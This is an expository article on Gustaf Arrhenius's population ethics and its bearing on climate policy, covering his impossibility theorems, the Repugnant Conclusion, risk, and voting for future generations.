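# Gustaf Arrhenius on climate ethics, population size and obligations to future generations

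## Arrhenius's case up to 2015 that climate policy must put a value on population size

Gustaf Arrhenius is a Swedish philosopher who works on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The field's first papers date from the late 1960s, and it became a subject in its own right only after the British philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Climate change has since given it a practical use, because emissions and the policies meant to cut them affect how many people will live in future, who they will be and how well they will live. Ordinary theories of justice are about how to divide benefits and burdens among a given group of people. Arrhenius (2017) pointed out in *Précis Population Ethics* that a policy with effects over generations has no such group to start from.

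Arrhenius completed a doctoral thesis, *Future Generations: A Challenge for Moral Theory*, at Uppsala in 2000. He has headed the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm since 2014. The institute announced in *Gustaf Arrhenius receives prolonged appointment as director of the institute* (2018) that its board had extended his term until 2026, and its profile page, *Gustaf Arrhenius*, still listed him as director in November 2025. From 2018 to 2024 he led a programme of about 33 researchers. In its plan, *Climate ethics and future generations* (2017), Arrhenius wrote that they would ask what to do about climate change when present choices also "determine who and how many people will exist".

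Arrhenius had already developed the argument behind that programme by 29 October 2015, when he presented it to a mixed audience at the Carnegie Council in New York. The transcript is Arrhenius (2018), in *Climate Change, Risk, and Population Ethics*. Arrhenius acknowledged that its first half draws heavily on the work of the philosopher John Broome.

### Catastrophe and the carbon budget

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 commits its members to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Negotiators have to decide what concentration of greenhouse gases is low enough, what path of global emissions would stay under it, and then how to share those emissions among nations. Philosophers have mostly written about the sharing, where questions of fairness are obvious. Arrhenius thought this was a mistake, because calling interference "dangerous" is a value judgment that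 nobody can make without some view of how bad it is that people die. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had earlier left such judgments to "socio-political processes". By 2014 it accepted that ethics could help and had brought in philosophers, including Broome.

What worried Arrhenius was the treatment of unlikely disasters. In the IPCC's low scenario, emissions peak between 2010 and 2020, fall steeply and turn negative after 2070, and warming stays at around 2 degrees. In its high scenario the central estimate is about 8 degrees by 2300, and the upper end of the range passes 12. Arrhenius doubted that the world would manage the low path. Even if China, the United States and the European Union kept the pledges they had made by 2015, all other countries would have had to cut emissions by 9 percent a year from 2014 to 2030.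 (Missing the low path does not put the world on the high one, of course; many courses lie between them.)

The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report gave a budget of about 2,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, counted from 1870, for a better than two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees. Humanity had emitted about 1,900 billion tonnes by 2011, which left 1,000 billion. Arrhenius objected that a two-thirds chance of success leaves a large chance of something worse, possibly much worse, and that the IPCC seemed to be going by the most likely outcome. This is a little unfair to the IPCC, because the sentence he quoted describes what a given chance of staying below 2 degrees would require, without recommending it. The objection is stronger against anyone who considers the budget good enough because it would probably keep warming below 2 degrees.

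Ships carry lifeboats that they will probably never launch, and people insure houses that will probably never burn. In both cases the sensible rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy sacrifices 10 units of value for certain and removes a 1.8 percent chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss without the policy is 18 units, so the policy is worth having, even though the disaster would not have happened in 982 cases out of 1,000.

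In 2007 the IPCC reported at least a two-thirds chance of warming between 1.4 and 3.1 degrees if greenhouse gases rose from 400 to 450 parts per million. According to Arrhenius, it did not mention that the same assumptions implied chances of about 7.1 percent for warming of 4 degrees and 1.8 percent for 6 degrees or more. He credited this point, and a comparison with aviation, to a 2013 Swedish newspaper article by the environmental scientist Johan Rockström and two co-authors. Aviation has about 30 serious accidents a year. If 1.8 percent of flights had one, there would be about 1,500 a day, or some 18,000 times as many.

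That comparison shows well how far 1.8 percent is from negligible. It is weaker as an argument that the risk is unacceptable, because how much risk people should accept depends partly on the cost of removing it, and decarbonising an economy has very different costs from making aircraft safe. The percentages are also out of date as odds of a 6-degree world, since they assume a concentration of 450 parts per million and rely on 2007 estimates of how strongly temperature responds to it. Arrhenius's argument does not depend on these figures, however. It requires only some real chance of an outcome so bad that it matters in the sum even after being multiplied by a small probability.

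### Why policy-makers cannot treat numbers as neutral

Calculating expected value requires a value for every outcome, and the outcomes of climate policy differ in how many people they contain. Climate change kills people through heat, storms, floods, famine and disease. Arrhenius cited a World Health Organization estimate of 150,000 deaths in the year 2000 and a 2009 estimate of more than 300,000 a year, but admitted not knowing how good either was. Climate change will also prevent people from being born. It could even cause human extinction, leaving no future people at all, which Arrhenius thought unlikely but counted as an existential risk. Arrhenius used Broome's phrase, the elephant in the room, for these effects on population, which policy-makers "almost universally ignore".

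One possible explanation for ignoring population size is what Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, the belief that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. If that were right, a government could consider only how well people live and ignore how many there are.

Arrhenius gave a short argument against the intuition of neutrality. It compares adding one of two equally large groups, B or C, to the present population, A. People in B would have very low but positive welfare, and people in C would have very high welfare. Welfare here means how good a life is for the person who lives it, and it is positive if the life is worth living. The intuition of neutrality implies that adding either group would result in a population exactly as good as A alone, so the two enlarged populations must be equally good. But surely it is better, other things being equal, to create the people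 with excellent lives. Arrhenius therefore gave up neutrality.

The step from "neither better nor worse" to "exactly as good" assumes that any two populations can be compared. Someone who rejects that assumption could say that A and the enlarged populations are not comparable, so C can be a better addition than B without contradiction. Arrhenius held that this does not save the intuition, but he referred listeners to his own and Broome's longer works for the reasons.

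Few people are neutral about creating miserable lives. Arrhenius suspected that most people instead believe in an asymmetry: the suffering a miserable person would undergo is a reason not to create that person, while the happiness a happy person would enjoy is no reason either way. This view is more plausible, but it leads to the same contradiction, because everyone in B and C has a life worth living and the asymmetry is neutral about creating such lives. A defender could retreat to a claim about choice, that we need not create anyone but, if we do, we should create the better-off. That may be a sound rule for would-be parents, but it does not tell a government whether a future with more people is better than one with fewer, and the expected-value sum requires that comparison.

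### Adding up welfare, or averaging it

If the number of people matters, one needs a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when the number, identity and welfare of people differ. In its fifth assessment report, which Arrhenius quoted with approval, the IPCC asked whether society should promote people's total wellbeing, their average wellbeing, "or something else", and said that the answer would make a great difference.

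In *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, a short note for the International Panel on Social Progress, Arrhenius and Campbell compared two futures. In one, people go on consuming at their descendants' expense while the population grows to ten billion per generation, most with lives barely worth living. In the other, there are about one billion people per generation, with very good lives. Arrhenius and Campbell thought most people would call the second future better. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, can imply the opposite. To use invented numbers, one billion people at welfare 80 have a total of 80 billion, while ten billion at welfare 10 have a total of 100 billion. Even if the crowded lives were worse than that, a large enough population would still have the higher total. At welfare 1, it would take just over 80 billion people, and at any positive level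 of welfare, however low, some number of people would be enough.

Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. It states that for any population with very high welfare, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit pictured such lives as consisting of potatoes and Muzak, with little in them that is good or bad. Arrhenius suggested they might also be short, at 35 years compared with 80.

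Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare per person. It gives the answer most people want here, since 80 is more than 10, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a population of 100 people at welfare 80 will grow in one of two ways. Either 5 people join whose lives are torment, at minus 50, or 50 people join whose lives are modest but worth living, at 10. Adding the 5 lowers the average to 73.8, while adding the 50 lowers it to 56.7 because there are more of them. The average view therefore implies that it is better to add the people in torment. Arrhenius uses the term "Sadistic Conclusion" for the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

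In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) argued against three of the many attempts to find a compromise between the two views or an alternative to them. One, from the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, subtracts a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding up. With a critical level of 20, ten billion people at welfare 10 count as a loss, so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But each of the 50 modest lives now counts as a loss of 10, and together they count as a greater loss than the 5 lives of torment.

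| Starting from 100 people at welfare 80 | Add 5 people at −50 | Add 50 people at 10 | Better addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 7,750 | 8,500 | The 50 |
| Average welfare | 73.8 | 56.7 | The 5 in torment |
| Total above a critical level of 20 | 5,650 | 5,500 | The 5 in torment |

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows with population size but levels off, so his theory ranks small populations roughly by total welfare and large ones roughly by average welfare. Arrhenius worked an example in which each extra person adds nine-tenths as much to the factor as the one before. If the population starts as one person at welfare 100, adding two people at plus 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at minus 1 gives about 94. Ng's theory therefore also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because it favours adding the person with negative welfare.

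The philosopher Theodore Sider avoided it in a different way. His formula ranks the people with positive welfare from best-off to worst-off and gives each a smaller weight than the last. If the weight halves each time, two people at 50 score 50 plus 25, or 75, while one person at 60 and another at 35 score 77.5. The unequal pair scores higher despite having less total welfare. Sider declined to endorse the formula because it favours inequality in this way.

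### The impossibility theorem of 2000

After enough of these repairs one begins to suspect that the fault is not in the formulas. Arrhenius proved as much. The theorem concerns every theory that ranks all possible populations by people's welfare alone, and it starts from six conditions that one would want such a theory to meet:

1. Dominance. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
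2. Addition. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
3. Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. There is some number of people, however large, such that adding that many excellent lives together with one life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding the same number of people in all with lives barely worth living.
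4. The theory does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion.
5. It does not imply the Sadistic Conclusion.
6. It does not imply the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, that a population with perfect equality can be worse than one of the same size with inequality and a lower average of positive welfare.

No theory meets all six conditions. This impossibility theorem is stronger than a list of failed proposals because it also applies to theories that nobody has proposed yet.

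Without the third condition, ranking populations by their worst-off member would meet the other five. But under that rule, if one person's life is slightly below zero, no amount of happiness for any number of other people can make up for it. Arrhenius thought this gave misery too much weight.

Another way to resist the proof is to deny that every pair of populations can be ranked. Arrhenius conceded that the proof needs a complete ranking, but replied that someone who cares only about welfare must give a welfare-based reason why a population of splendid lives can't be compared with a population of drab ones. The obvious reason is that one person's welfare can never be compared with another's, but that would leave far too little comparable. Arrhenius suspected, but did not claim to have shown, that this approach offers no satisfactory solution.

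Arrhenius argued that the theorems are a problem for every moral theory, utilitarian or not, on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal. He thought a theory that gave welfare no weight even then would be hard to take seriously. The IPCC made a similar point about policy in 2014: "So far, no consensus has emerged about the value of population." It added that different theories lead to very different conclusions about climate policies and that the literature had largely ignored the difficulty.

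### What to do about the theorem

Arrhenius and Campbell saw only three options, none of which they thought easy: abandon one of the conditions, become a moral sceptic, or explain away the significance of the theorems. Scepticism would mean that people do nothing wrong by wasting the earth's resources and leaving misery behind them, which Arrhenius found very hard to accept.

Knutsson (2024) finds it quite easy to abandon a condition. He criticises the six numbered theorems that Arrhenius developed in the thesis and in later papers. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, by Thomas, gives compact proofs of these theorems, with a correction to the sixth. Four of the six assume that higher welfare for people who are already happy can make up for someone else's negative welfare. The third condition in the list above closely resembles that assumption. Knutsson thinks the assumption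 is plainly false and that a theory should reject such trade-offs, so he learns nothing from a proof that relies on them. He also objects that Arrhenius described the conditions as ones "which everyone seems to agree" on, when several philosophers have disagreed in print.

The complaint is fair, because "everyone" was too strong and a theorem is only as compelling as its premises. The remaining two theorems are harder to dismiss, because everybody in them has a life worth living, so no one's misery is being outweighed. The first uses a condition called Quantity, which says that a large enough increase in numbers can always make up for a slight drop in welfare. Thomas shows that applying this condition repeatedly leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Knutsson rejects Quantity too, but his general answer to both theorems is that positive welfare does not exist, and he accepts the implication that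 the best possible population size is zero. Someone who only wants to keep the suffering of the miserable from being outweighed can reject the other four theorems on Knutsson's grounds. Rejecting these two on his grounds also requires believing that a world without people would be no loss, which few people who worry about climate change believe.

At the end of the 2015 talk, Arrhenius leaned towards the third option. The theorems cover all possible populations, whereas a government compares a handful of policies. He suggested that climate policy can perhaps do without a full theory and rely on partial principles that hardly anyone disputes, such as that it is better if people are better off, and that we should not increase the number of people who suffer. He called this an undeveloped hunch, and only later worked it out with co-authors. If one policy leaves the same number of people better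 off than another and adds no suffering, the two principles are enough to show that it is better, without any discussion of the Repugnant Conclusion. But they don't determine whether one billion people at welfare 80 is better than ten billion at 10, because nobody in either future has a life not worth living and the larger one has more people in it. Arrhenius said that how often real policies present this second kind of choice is a question for demographers as much as for philosophers. He added that we might also try to avoid situations that force us to make it.

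## The 2021 argument that climate policy need not wait for a theory of population value

In 2015, Arrhenius suspected that governments might be able to choose a climate policy without first settling how to value population. He developed this idea into two arguments with the philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2021).

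Arrhenius and his co-authors were answering a worry that Broome had set out in 2012. Nobody knows what value to put on a loss of population, which may be a large part of what would make a climate catastrophe bad. Broome thought this uncertainty "prevents us from working out what we should do", and climate change leaves no time to resolve it first. They replied that this worry is not obviously well founded. Their arguments support this cautious conclusion better than a bolder one.

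### Policies that every theory might favour

Rival theories of population value cause trouble for a government only if they recommend different policies. Arrhenius and colleagues used an invented graph to show how they might agree. It plots how good the future is against how far the world decarbonises, from 0 to 100 percent. On both total and average utilitarianism, the curve rises all the way to 100. The total curve gets steeper, so stopping at 90 percent would be much worse than reaching 100, while the average curve flattens, so 90 percent would be nearly as good. Economists call a best option at the limit of what is possible a corner solution. Here both theories have the same corner solution, so a government could decarbonise fully without deciding between them. It would also not need a common scale for the two theories' units of value, which is a notorious difficulty in averaging the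 verdicts of several theories.

Their more realistic example is a programme in developing countries that improves the education and social status of young women. The women and those around them live better lives. Some choose to have fewer children, so some people who would have had lives worth living are never born this century, which total utilitarianism counts as a loss. But slower warming and faster development raise welfare later, and by reducing the threat from climate change, the programme is expected to add more lives in the long run than it prevents now. Because both average welfare and the expected number of lives rise, the authors concluded that every plausible axiology in the literature would favour the programme.

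The argument depends almost entirely on its claim about the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme leads to 500 million fewer births this century and that a climate catastrophe would prevent 100 billion later lives. If the programme makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, it adds a billion expected lives and is better under total utilitarianism. If it makes the catastrophe only a tenth of a point less likely, it adds 100 million, and is worse under total utilitarianism unless the gains in welfare are large enough to make up the difference.

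Arrhenius and colleagues admitted that real climate policy may offer no option that is best on every view, and pointed out that political capital is scarce. A politician who must trade a climate target against, say, a health reform needs to know how much worse 95 percent decarbonisation is than 100 percent, and the two curves differ on this even though they peak at the same place. Animals may be a further exception. Ecological forces tend to change their numbers more than how well each one lives, so total and average views that include animals could imply very different policies.

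### A climate-economy model as a test

The chapter cites *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) for a detailed evaluation of the education example. The paper's findings are awkward for the chapter, even though Budolfson and Spears were two of the paper's three lead authors.

The 2017 paper uses DICE, a model for which the economist William Nordhaus received a Nobel prize in 2018. In the model, economic output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys a share of later output. The model finds the path of carbon prices that maximises welfare over time, with future welfare discounted at 1.5 percent a year. Scovronick and colleagues ran it on the United Nations' high, medium and low population projections, once with a total objective and once with an average one. Only the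 total objective multiplies the average welfare in each period by the number of people then alive.

| Result | Total utilitarianism | Average utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best 2025 carbon price if population follows the high path instead of the low one | 85% | 5% |
| Value of the high-population future (medium = 100) | 192.3 | 99.5 |
| Value of the low-population future (medium = 100) | 40.4 | 100.6 |

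The first row gives each view's response to the population forecast, so the gap between the views has to be inferred from the two figures. Since 1.85 divided by 1.05 is about 1.76, the two views' prices cannot be equal under both forecasts, and under at least one of them the higher price must exceed the lower by at least about a third. On the total view, complete decarbonisation also comes more than half a century later with the low population than with the high one, and with a still smaller population it is never the best policy. So the corner in the chapter's graph is not guaranteed even for total utilitarianism. Scovronick and colleagues wrote that the way society values future population "importantly determines mitigation decisions", which reads like a yes to the question in the chapter's title.

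Much of the disagreement over carbon prices, however, comes from one decision about how to average. In the appendix, Scovronick and colleagues explain that their version of the average view takes the average within each period and then adds up the periods. A given loss per person in 2100 therefore counts the same whether eight billion people suffer it or twelve billion. One could instead divide all discounted welfare by the discounted number of people who ever live. DICE takes the population forecast as given, so this divisor is the same for every carbon price, and the average view gives the same optimal price as the total view. Critical-level theories also give that price, because they subtract the same amount from every option. Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy*, make a similar point about averages taken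 over all time. For decisions about how much to cut emissions with a fixed population, the first reply is therefore stronger than the 2017 headline figures suggest.

It holds less well for policies that change the number of people. In the lower rows of the table, the low-population future scores slightly better on the average view and far worse on the total view. The exact percentages depend on the critical level built into DICE, an income of about $3,775 a year. With a critical level of zero, the low-population future scores 77.7 instead of 40.4, which is still a large loss. The high- and low-population futures come out equally good only if the critical level is about $43,900, roughly the income per head of the United Kingdom at the time.

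Scovronick and colleagues accepted that total utilitarianism could still favour a policy that lowers fertility if its other benefits were large enough. The chapter's education programme is supposed to be such a policy. But in the DICE model, warming does not affect how many people live, and there are no tipping points. Its results therefore cannot confirm that the programme would lead to more lives in the long run, and the model leaves out the kind of catastrophe that worried Broome.

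Budolfson and Spears (2022), writing without Arrhenius, later defended the first reply differently in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*. They argue that politics will probably not permit anything near the mitigation that is optimal in the models. Suppose the best carbon price is $60 under one theory and $40 under another, but voters will accept no more than $20 (the numbers are invented). Then $20 is the best feasible price under both theories. This is a better argument than the original graph because it works even when the theories have different optima, as long as each optimum is beyond what is feasible. But it leaves open how hard a government should work to make a higher price feasible, and what it should give up in exchange. Budolfson and Spears still conclude that uncertainty about population ethics "presents no important problem for policy-making".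 That conclusion is much stronger than anything in the 2021 chapter, and the 2017 results on population size count against it.

### Theories that apply only to populations of realistic size

The chapter's second reply concerns the impossibility theorems. The Repugnant Conclusion sets no limit on the number of drab lives, and Arrhenius's proofs rely on there being no limit, but real policies can affect only so many people. The argument works even with a limit as high as 10⁸⁰, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe, or 10⁵⁸, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create with the energy available.

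To show what a limit makes possible, the authors used a general formula that covers many theories at once:

W = g(n) [ h( (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) ) − h( f(a) ) ]

W is the value of a population, n is its size, xᵢ is the welfare of person i, and a is a critical level of zero or more. The functions f, g and h never decrease. The functions f and h allow a theory to give extra weight to the worse-off or to equality. If f and h return their inputs unchanged, the formula reduces to g(n) multiplied by the amount by which average welfare exceeds a.

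When a is zero, the familiar theories differ only in g. If g(n) = n, the formula multiplies average welfare by the number of people, which is total utilitarianism. If g is constant, only the average matters. If g rises with n but levels off, the result is Ng's compromise. The formula does not cover theories that weight people by their rank, such as Sider's, or theories on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

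Now let g(n) equal n up to the limit, N, and stay constant beyond it. The theory then ranks every population that a policy could bring about exactly as total utilitarianism does. Beyond N, extra people affect a population's value only by changing the average. A population of N people at welfare 100 has a value of 100N, while a population at welfare 1 can never have a value above N, however large it grows. No number of lives at welfare 1 is therefore better than N lives at welfare 100, so the theory does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

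Arrhenius and colleagues used theories of this kind to prove a possibility theorem. They kept the 2000 theorem's ban on the Repugnant Conclusion unchanged and restricted its other five conditions to populations within the limit. Some complete rankings of populations satisfy all six conditions, including the one given by the theory just described. Outside the limit, that theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion, as Ng's does, but this does not violate the restricted conditions. Average utilitarianism does violate them, because it implies the Sadistic Conclusion for populations well within the limit.

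Anyone who accepted the original conditions must accept the restricted ones, which make the same claims about fewer cases. Within the limit, however, the theory is identical to total utilitarianism, so it can reassure only people who already find that view attractive for realistic cases, as the authors acknowledged. In the earlier choice between one billion very good lives and ten billion much poorer ones, both populations are far below any limit the authors suggested, so the new theory still ranks the larger population higher. Most people's objection to total utilitarianism in this case is unrelated to infinity.

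The authors raised a version of this objection themselves. Suppose that the limit is 10⁵⁸ lives, that a life barely worth living has a welfare of 1, and that an excellent life has a welfare of 100. Then 10⁵⁸ drab lives have a total welfare of 10⁵⁸, which is more than the total for any population of fewer than 10⁵⁶ excellent lives. Total utilitarianism therefore prefers the drab population to any excellent population below that size. Parfit's original statement of the Repugnant Conclusion required only an excellent population of at least ten billion (10¹⁰).

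If the limit is lowered to one trillion lives and the ratio of welfare stays the same, the threshold falls to ten billion. Within that limit, no population with lives barely worth living can outweigh an excellent population larger than Parfit's minimum. But a trillion is a plausible limit only on the number of people alive at one time, since humanity could exceed it over a long enough future. Arrhenius and colleagues left open whether people find the conclusion repugnant only because population size has no limit, or whether a sufficiently extreme exchange of quality for quantity is enough. They warned that if such an exchange is enough, there might be new impossibility theorems that hold within the limit, though they had not proved any.

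In an appendix to the uncorrected proof of the chapter, they consider a reader who dislikes a g that changes course at the limit and wants it to be smooth, meaning infinitely differentiable. They claim that every such function is a polynomial. A polynomial that equals n up to the limit must equal n everywhere, so requiring smoothness would lead back to total utilitarianism and the Repugnant Conclusion. The claim is false, because the exponential function is infinitely differentiable and is not a polynomial. Some infinitely differentiable functions also equal n up to a limit and then level off gradually towards an upper bound. The argument needs a stronger property, analyticity, which means that near every point the function equals a convergent power series. Analyticity is a lot to demand of a theory of value, and a reader who only wants g to be smooth can still use the second reply.

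### Whether a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

Climate policy might also have less need to wait for a theory of population value if such a theory did not have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement in *Utilitas*, 29 signatories agree that implying the conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. They do not endorse the conclusion, and their reasons differ. Some distrust intuitions about enormous numbers. Others think a theory can imply the conclusion without ever recommending anything repugnant in practice, and for this Zuber and colleagues cite the chapter by Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears. Broome, Ng, Budolfson and Spears signed the statement, but Arrhenius did not.

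We can't infer his reasons from his absence from the list, but the chapter contains one that would explain it. Some of his later theorems rely on the Very Repugnant Conclusion instead of the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible ones, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may still reject this one, and the theorems are then as troublesome as before.

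### When no policy leads to a certain population

The theorems so far are about ranking populations, as if a government could simply pick one. But a climate policy is a prospect, an option that may lead to any of several populations, each with some probability. The traditional conditions do not cover prospects, so it might seem that one could accept them all and still hope for a consistent ranking of the options that governments actually have.

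Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, use a principle called state-wise dominance to rule out this hope. A state is a way the world might turn out, such as the climate responding strongly or weakly to carbon dioxide. The principle says that one prospect is at least as good as another if it leads to at least as good a population in every state, and better if it also leads to a better population in some state that might be actual. In their illustration, one option gives a woman called Ann a life of suffering in both of two states, while another, which is surely better, gives her the same suffering in one state and an excellent life in the other.

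Let X be a population of excellent lives and Y a vast population of lives barely worth living. Repeated use of the condition Quantity implies that some enormous population of drab lives is at least as good as X. Y is the same size as that population and everyone in Y is slightly better off, so Y is better than X. The familiar contradiction follows because a further condition, Quality, rules out the Repugnant Conclusion and implies that X is at least as good as Y. Suppose a government must choose between two policies whose results depend partly on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, both policies lead to the same population. If it lands tails, the first leads to X and the second to Y. State-wise dominance then implies both that the second policy is better than the first, because Y is better than X, and that the first is at least as good as the second, because X is at least as good as Y.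 The contradiction therefore applies to policies as well as populations, even if the chance of tails is one in a million.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove that the same happens with any set of conditions that no ranking of risk-free outcomes can satisfy. Rejecting state-wise dominance is an unattractive way to avoid this result when welfare and probability are all that matter. Some philosophers reject it because they care about giving people fair chances, so the paper includes further theorems that assume a weaker version of the principle or do without it.

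This does not refute the second reply in the 2021 chapter. Dominance can only extend an existing contradiction from populations to prospects, and nobody in that chapter had derived one within a realistic limit. But it does mean that uncertainty about the climate does not by itself help a government avoid such a contradiction. If somebody proves an impossibility theorem for populations of realistic size, it will hold for climate policies too.

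Risk also creates a new problem for theories that rank prospects by expected value. Suppose a government can choose between a wonderful population worth 1,000 for certain and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of a terrible population worth minus 1,000. If the remaining 1 percent leads to a population worth more than 199,000, the gamble has the higher expected value. When a theory sets no upper limit on value, a good enough unlikely outcome can always outweigh a terrible one, however probable the terrible one is. Total utilitarianism can therefore recommend near-certain misery, and average utilitarianism can recommend a near-certain vast population of drab lives. People praise each theory for avoiding that result when nothing is uncertain.

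An upper limit on value would prevent this. The average view needs only a cap on individual welfare, while the total view also needs a cap on population size. Arrhenius and Stefánsson are sceptical of such limits, though they grant that their results may be some reason to reconsider. A limit as high as 10⁵⁸ lives would still give little protection. One chance in 10⁴⁰ of reaching it, with everyone at welfare 1, adds 10¹⁸ to the expected total, a million times the total for ten billion people at welfare 100. In 2015 Arrhenius used expected value to argue that a 1.8 percent chance of extreme warming should count for a great deal. Anyone who accepts that argument but does not want climate policy to depend on one chance in 10⁴⁰ has to explain how the two cases differ.

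## Duties to people who may never exist, from voting to human extinction

One way to take future people into account is to rank outcomes by their value, and another is to give them a say in the decisions that affect them. Arrhenius examined the second approach in *Democratic Representation of Future Generations and Population Ethics*, a paper in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), edited by Roussos and Bowman. He found that one natural way of carrying it out leads back to total utilitarianism.

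### Votes for people who do not yet exist

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to take part in it, so a democracy needs another way to decide. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius finds the All Affected Principle the most promising solution. It says that the people relevantly affected by a decision ought to have influence over it, to a degree that depends on how much it affects them. Today's emissions will affect people who are not yet born, so the principle seems to imply that they should have influence over climate policy now. They cannot vote, but a proxy could act for them, as one could for small children.

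In a thought experiment, Arrhenius asked what perfect proxies would do. Each possible future person has a guardian angel, who votes for whichever option is best for that person alone. Each vote has a weight proportional to what the person has at stake, an idea from the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey. If a person exists under both options, her stake is the difference in her welfare between them. If she exists under only one, her stake is her welfare there, and her angel votes to bring her into existence if that welfare would be positive and against it if it would be negative. Living adults vote for themselves, with weights worked out in the same way.

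The result takes one line:

V(A) − V(B) = Σ [wᵢ(A) − wᵢ(B)] = W(A) − W(B)

V(A) is the weighted vote for option A, wᵢ(A) is the welfare of person i under A, or zero if she never exists there, and W(A) is total welfare under A. Each person adds the difference in her welfare between A and B to the votes for the option under which she is better off, and the formula subtracts B's votes from A's. The option with more votes is therefore always the one with more total welfare. Brighouse and Fleurbaey had an informal version of this theorem for a fixed group of people, and Arrhenius extended it to groups that vary.

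Suppose A would contain 10 people at welfare 90, B would contain 1,000 different people at welfare 1, and nobody else has anything at stake. The angels for A cast 900 votes and the angels for B cast 1,000, so B wins. With enough people, B would win however good the lives in A were, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Equal votes would not help, because A would then lose by 1,000 to 10, and would lose even if B contained only 11 people.

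People who are already alive can lose in the same way. Suppose 10 living people have welfare 90 under A but only 1 under B, and B also adds 900 new people at welfare 1. The living have 89 each at stake, so they cast 890 votes for A, but the angels of the 900 new people cast 900 votes for B.

Arrhenius allowed two readings of this result. It may refute this way of representing future people, since letting them crowd out the influence of the living looks like the opposite of democracy. Or it may be a new reason, derived partly from democratic intuitions, to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. That reason seems weak, because once each vote is weighted by the welfare at stake, counting votes is the same as adding up welfare. Anyone who doubts total utilitarianism has the same grounds for doubting the weights.

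One could keep the All Affected Principle and change the rest. Arrhenius pointed out that not every effect on welfare should give a person influence. Someone disgusted by what a neighbour reads should have no power over it, however strong the disgust. Influence can also take forms other than a vote, such as a right to speak or a veto. A veto for anyone facing a catastrophic loss would protect the 10 living people in the last example. Arrhenius did not settle which kinds of influence people and their angels should have. Replacing welfare with another measure of people's interests would not be enough, because if the new measure allows the same arithmetic, the vote will maximise its total instead.

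### Whether existing can be better than never existing

The theorem assumes that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Broome denied this. He argued that if it were better for Ann to exist, it would have been worse for her never to have existed, but then there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for. Arrhenius and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that existing can be better for Ann even if never existing would not have been worse for her. By "better for Ann" they mean that, given that she exists, someone who cares only about her, such as a guardian angel, can have reason to prefer that she exists. Had she never existed, nothing would have been better or worse for her.

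This reply makes the assumption defensible, but it also suggests that the two groups have unequal stakes in the vote. If the 900 possible people lose, they never exist, which on this account is not worse for any of them, whereas each of the 10 living people would be much worse off if they lost. Someone can therefore agree with Arrhenius and Rabinowicz that existence benefits people and still doubt that merely possible people should get a full vote.

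On Broome's view, nothing is at stake for contingent people, those who exist in only one of the two outcomes compared. The angels voting for them therefore abstain, and the 10 living people win by 890 votes to none. With these abstentions, the vote ranks options by the total welfare of the people who exist under both. Arrhenius observed that most future people are contingent in some comparison, so present people would probably "rule the world".

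This alternative is hard to accept because it ignores the misery as well as the happiness of people who would exist under only one of the policies being compared. A policy that made the living slightly richer and created a thousand people in torment would rank above one that did neither. The rankings can also be circular. Suppose policy 1 creates Ann at welfare 1 and Ben at 2, policy 2 creates Ben at 1 and Cal at 2, and policy 3 creates Cal at 1 and Ann at 2. Each comparison depends only on the person who exists under both policies. Ben is better off under policy 1 than policy 2, Cal is better off under policy 2 than policy 3, and Ann is better off under policy 3 than policy 1, so policy 1 beats policy 2, policy 2 beats policy 3, and policy 3 beats policy 1.

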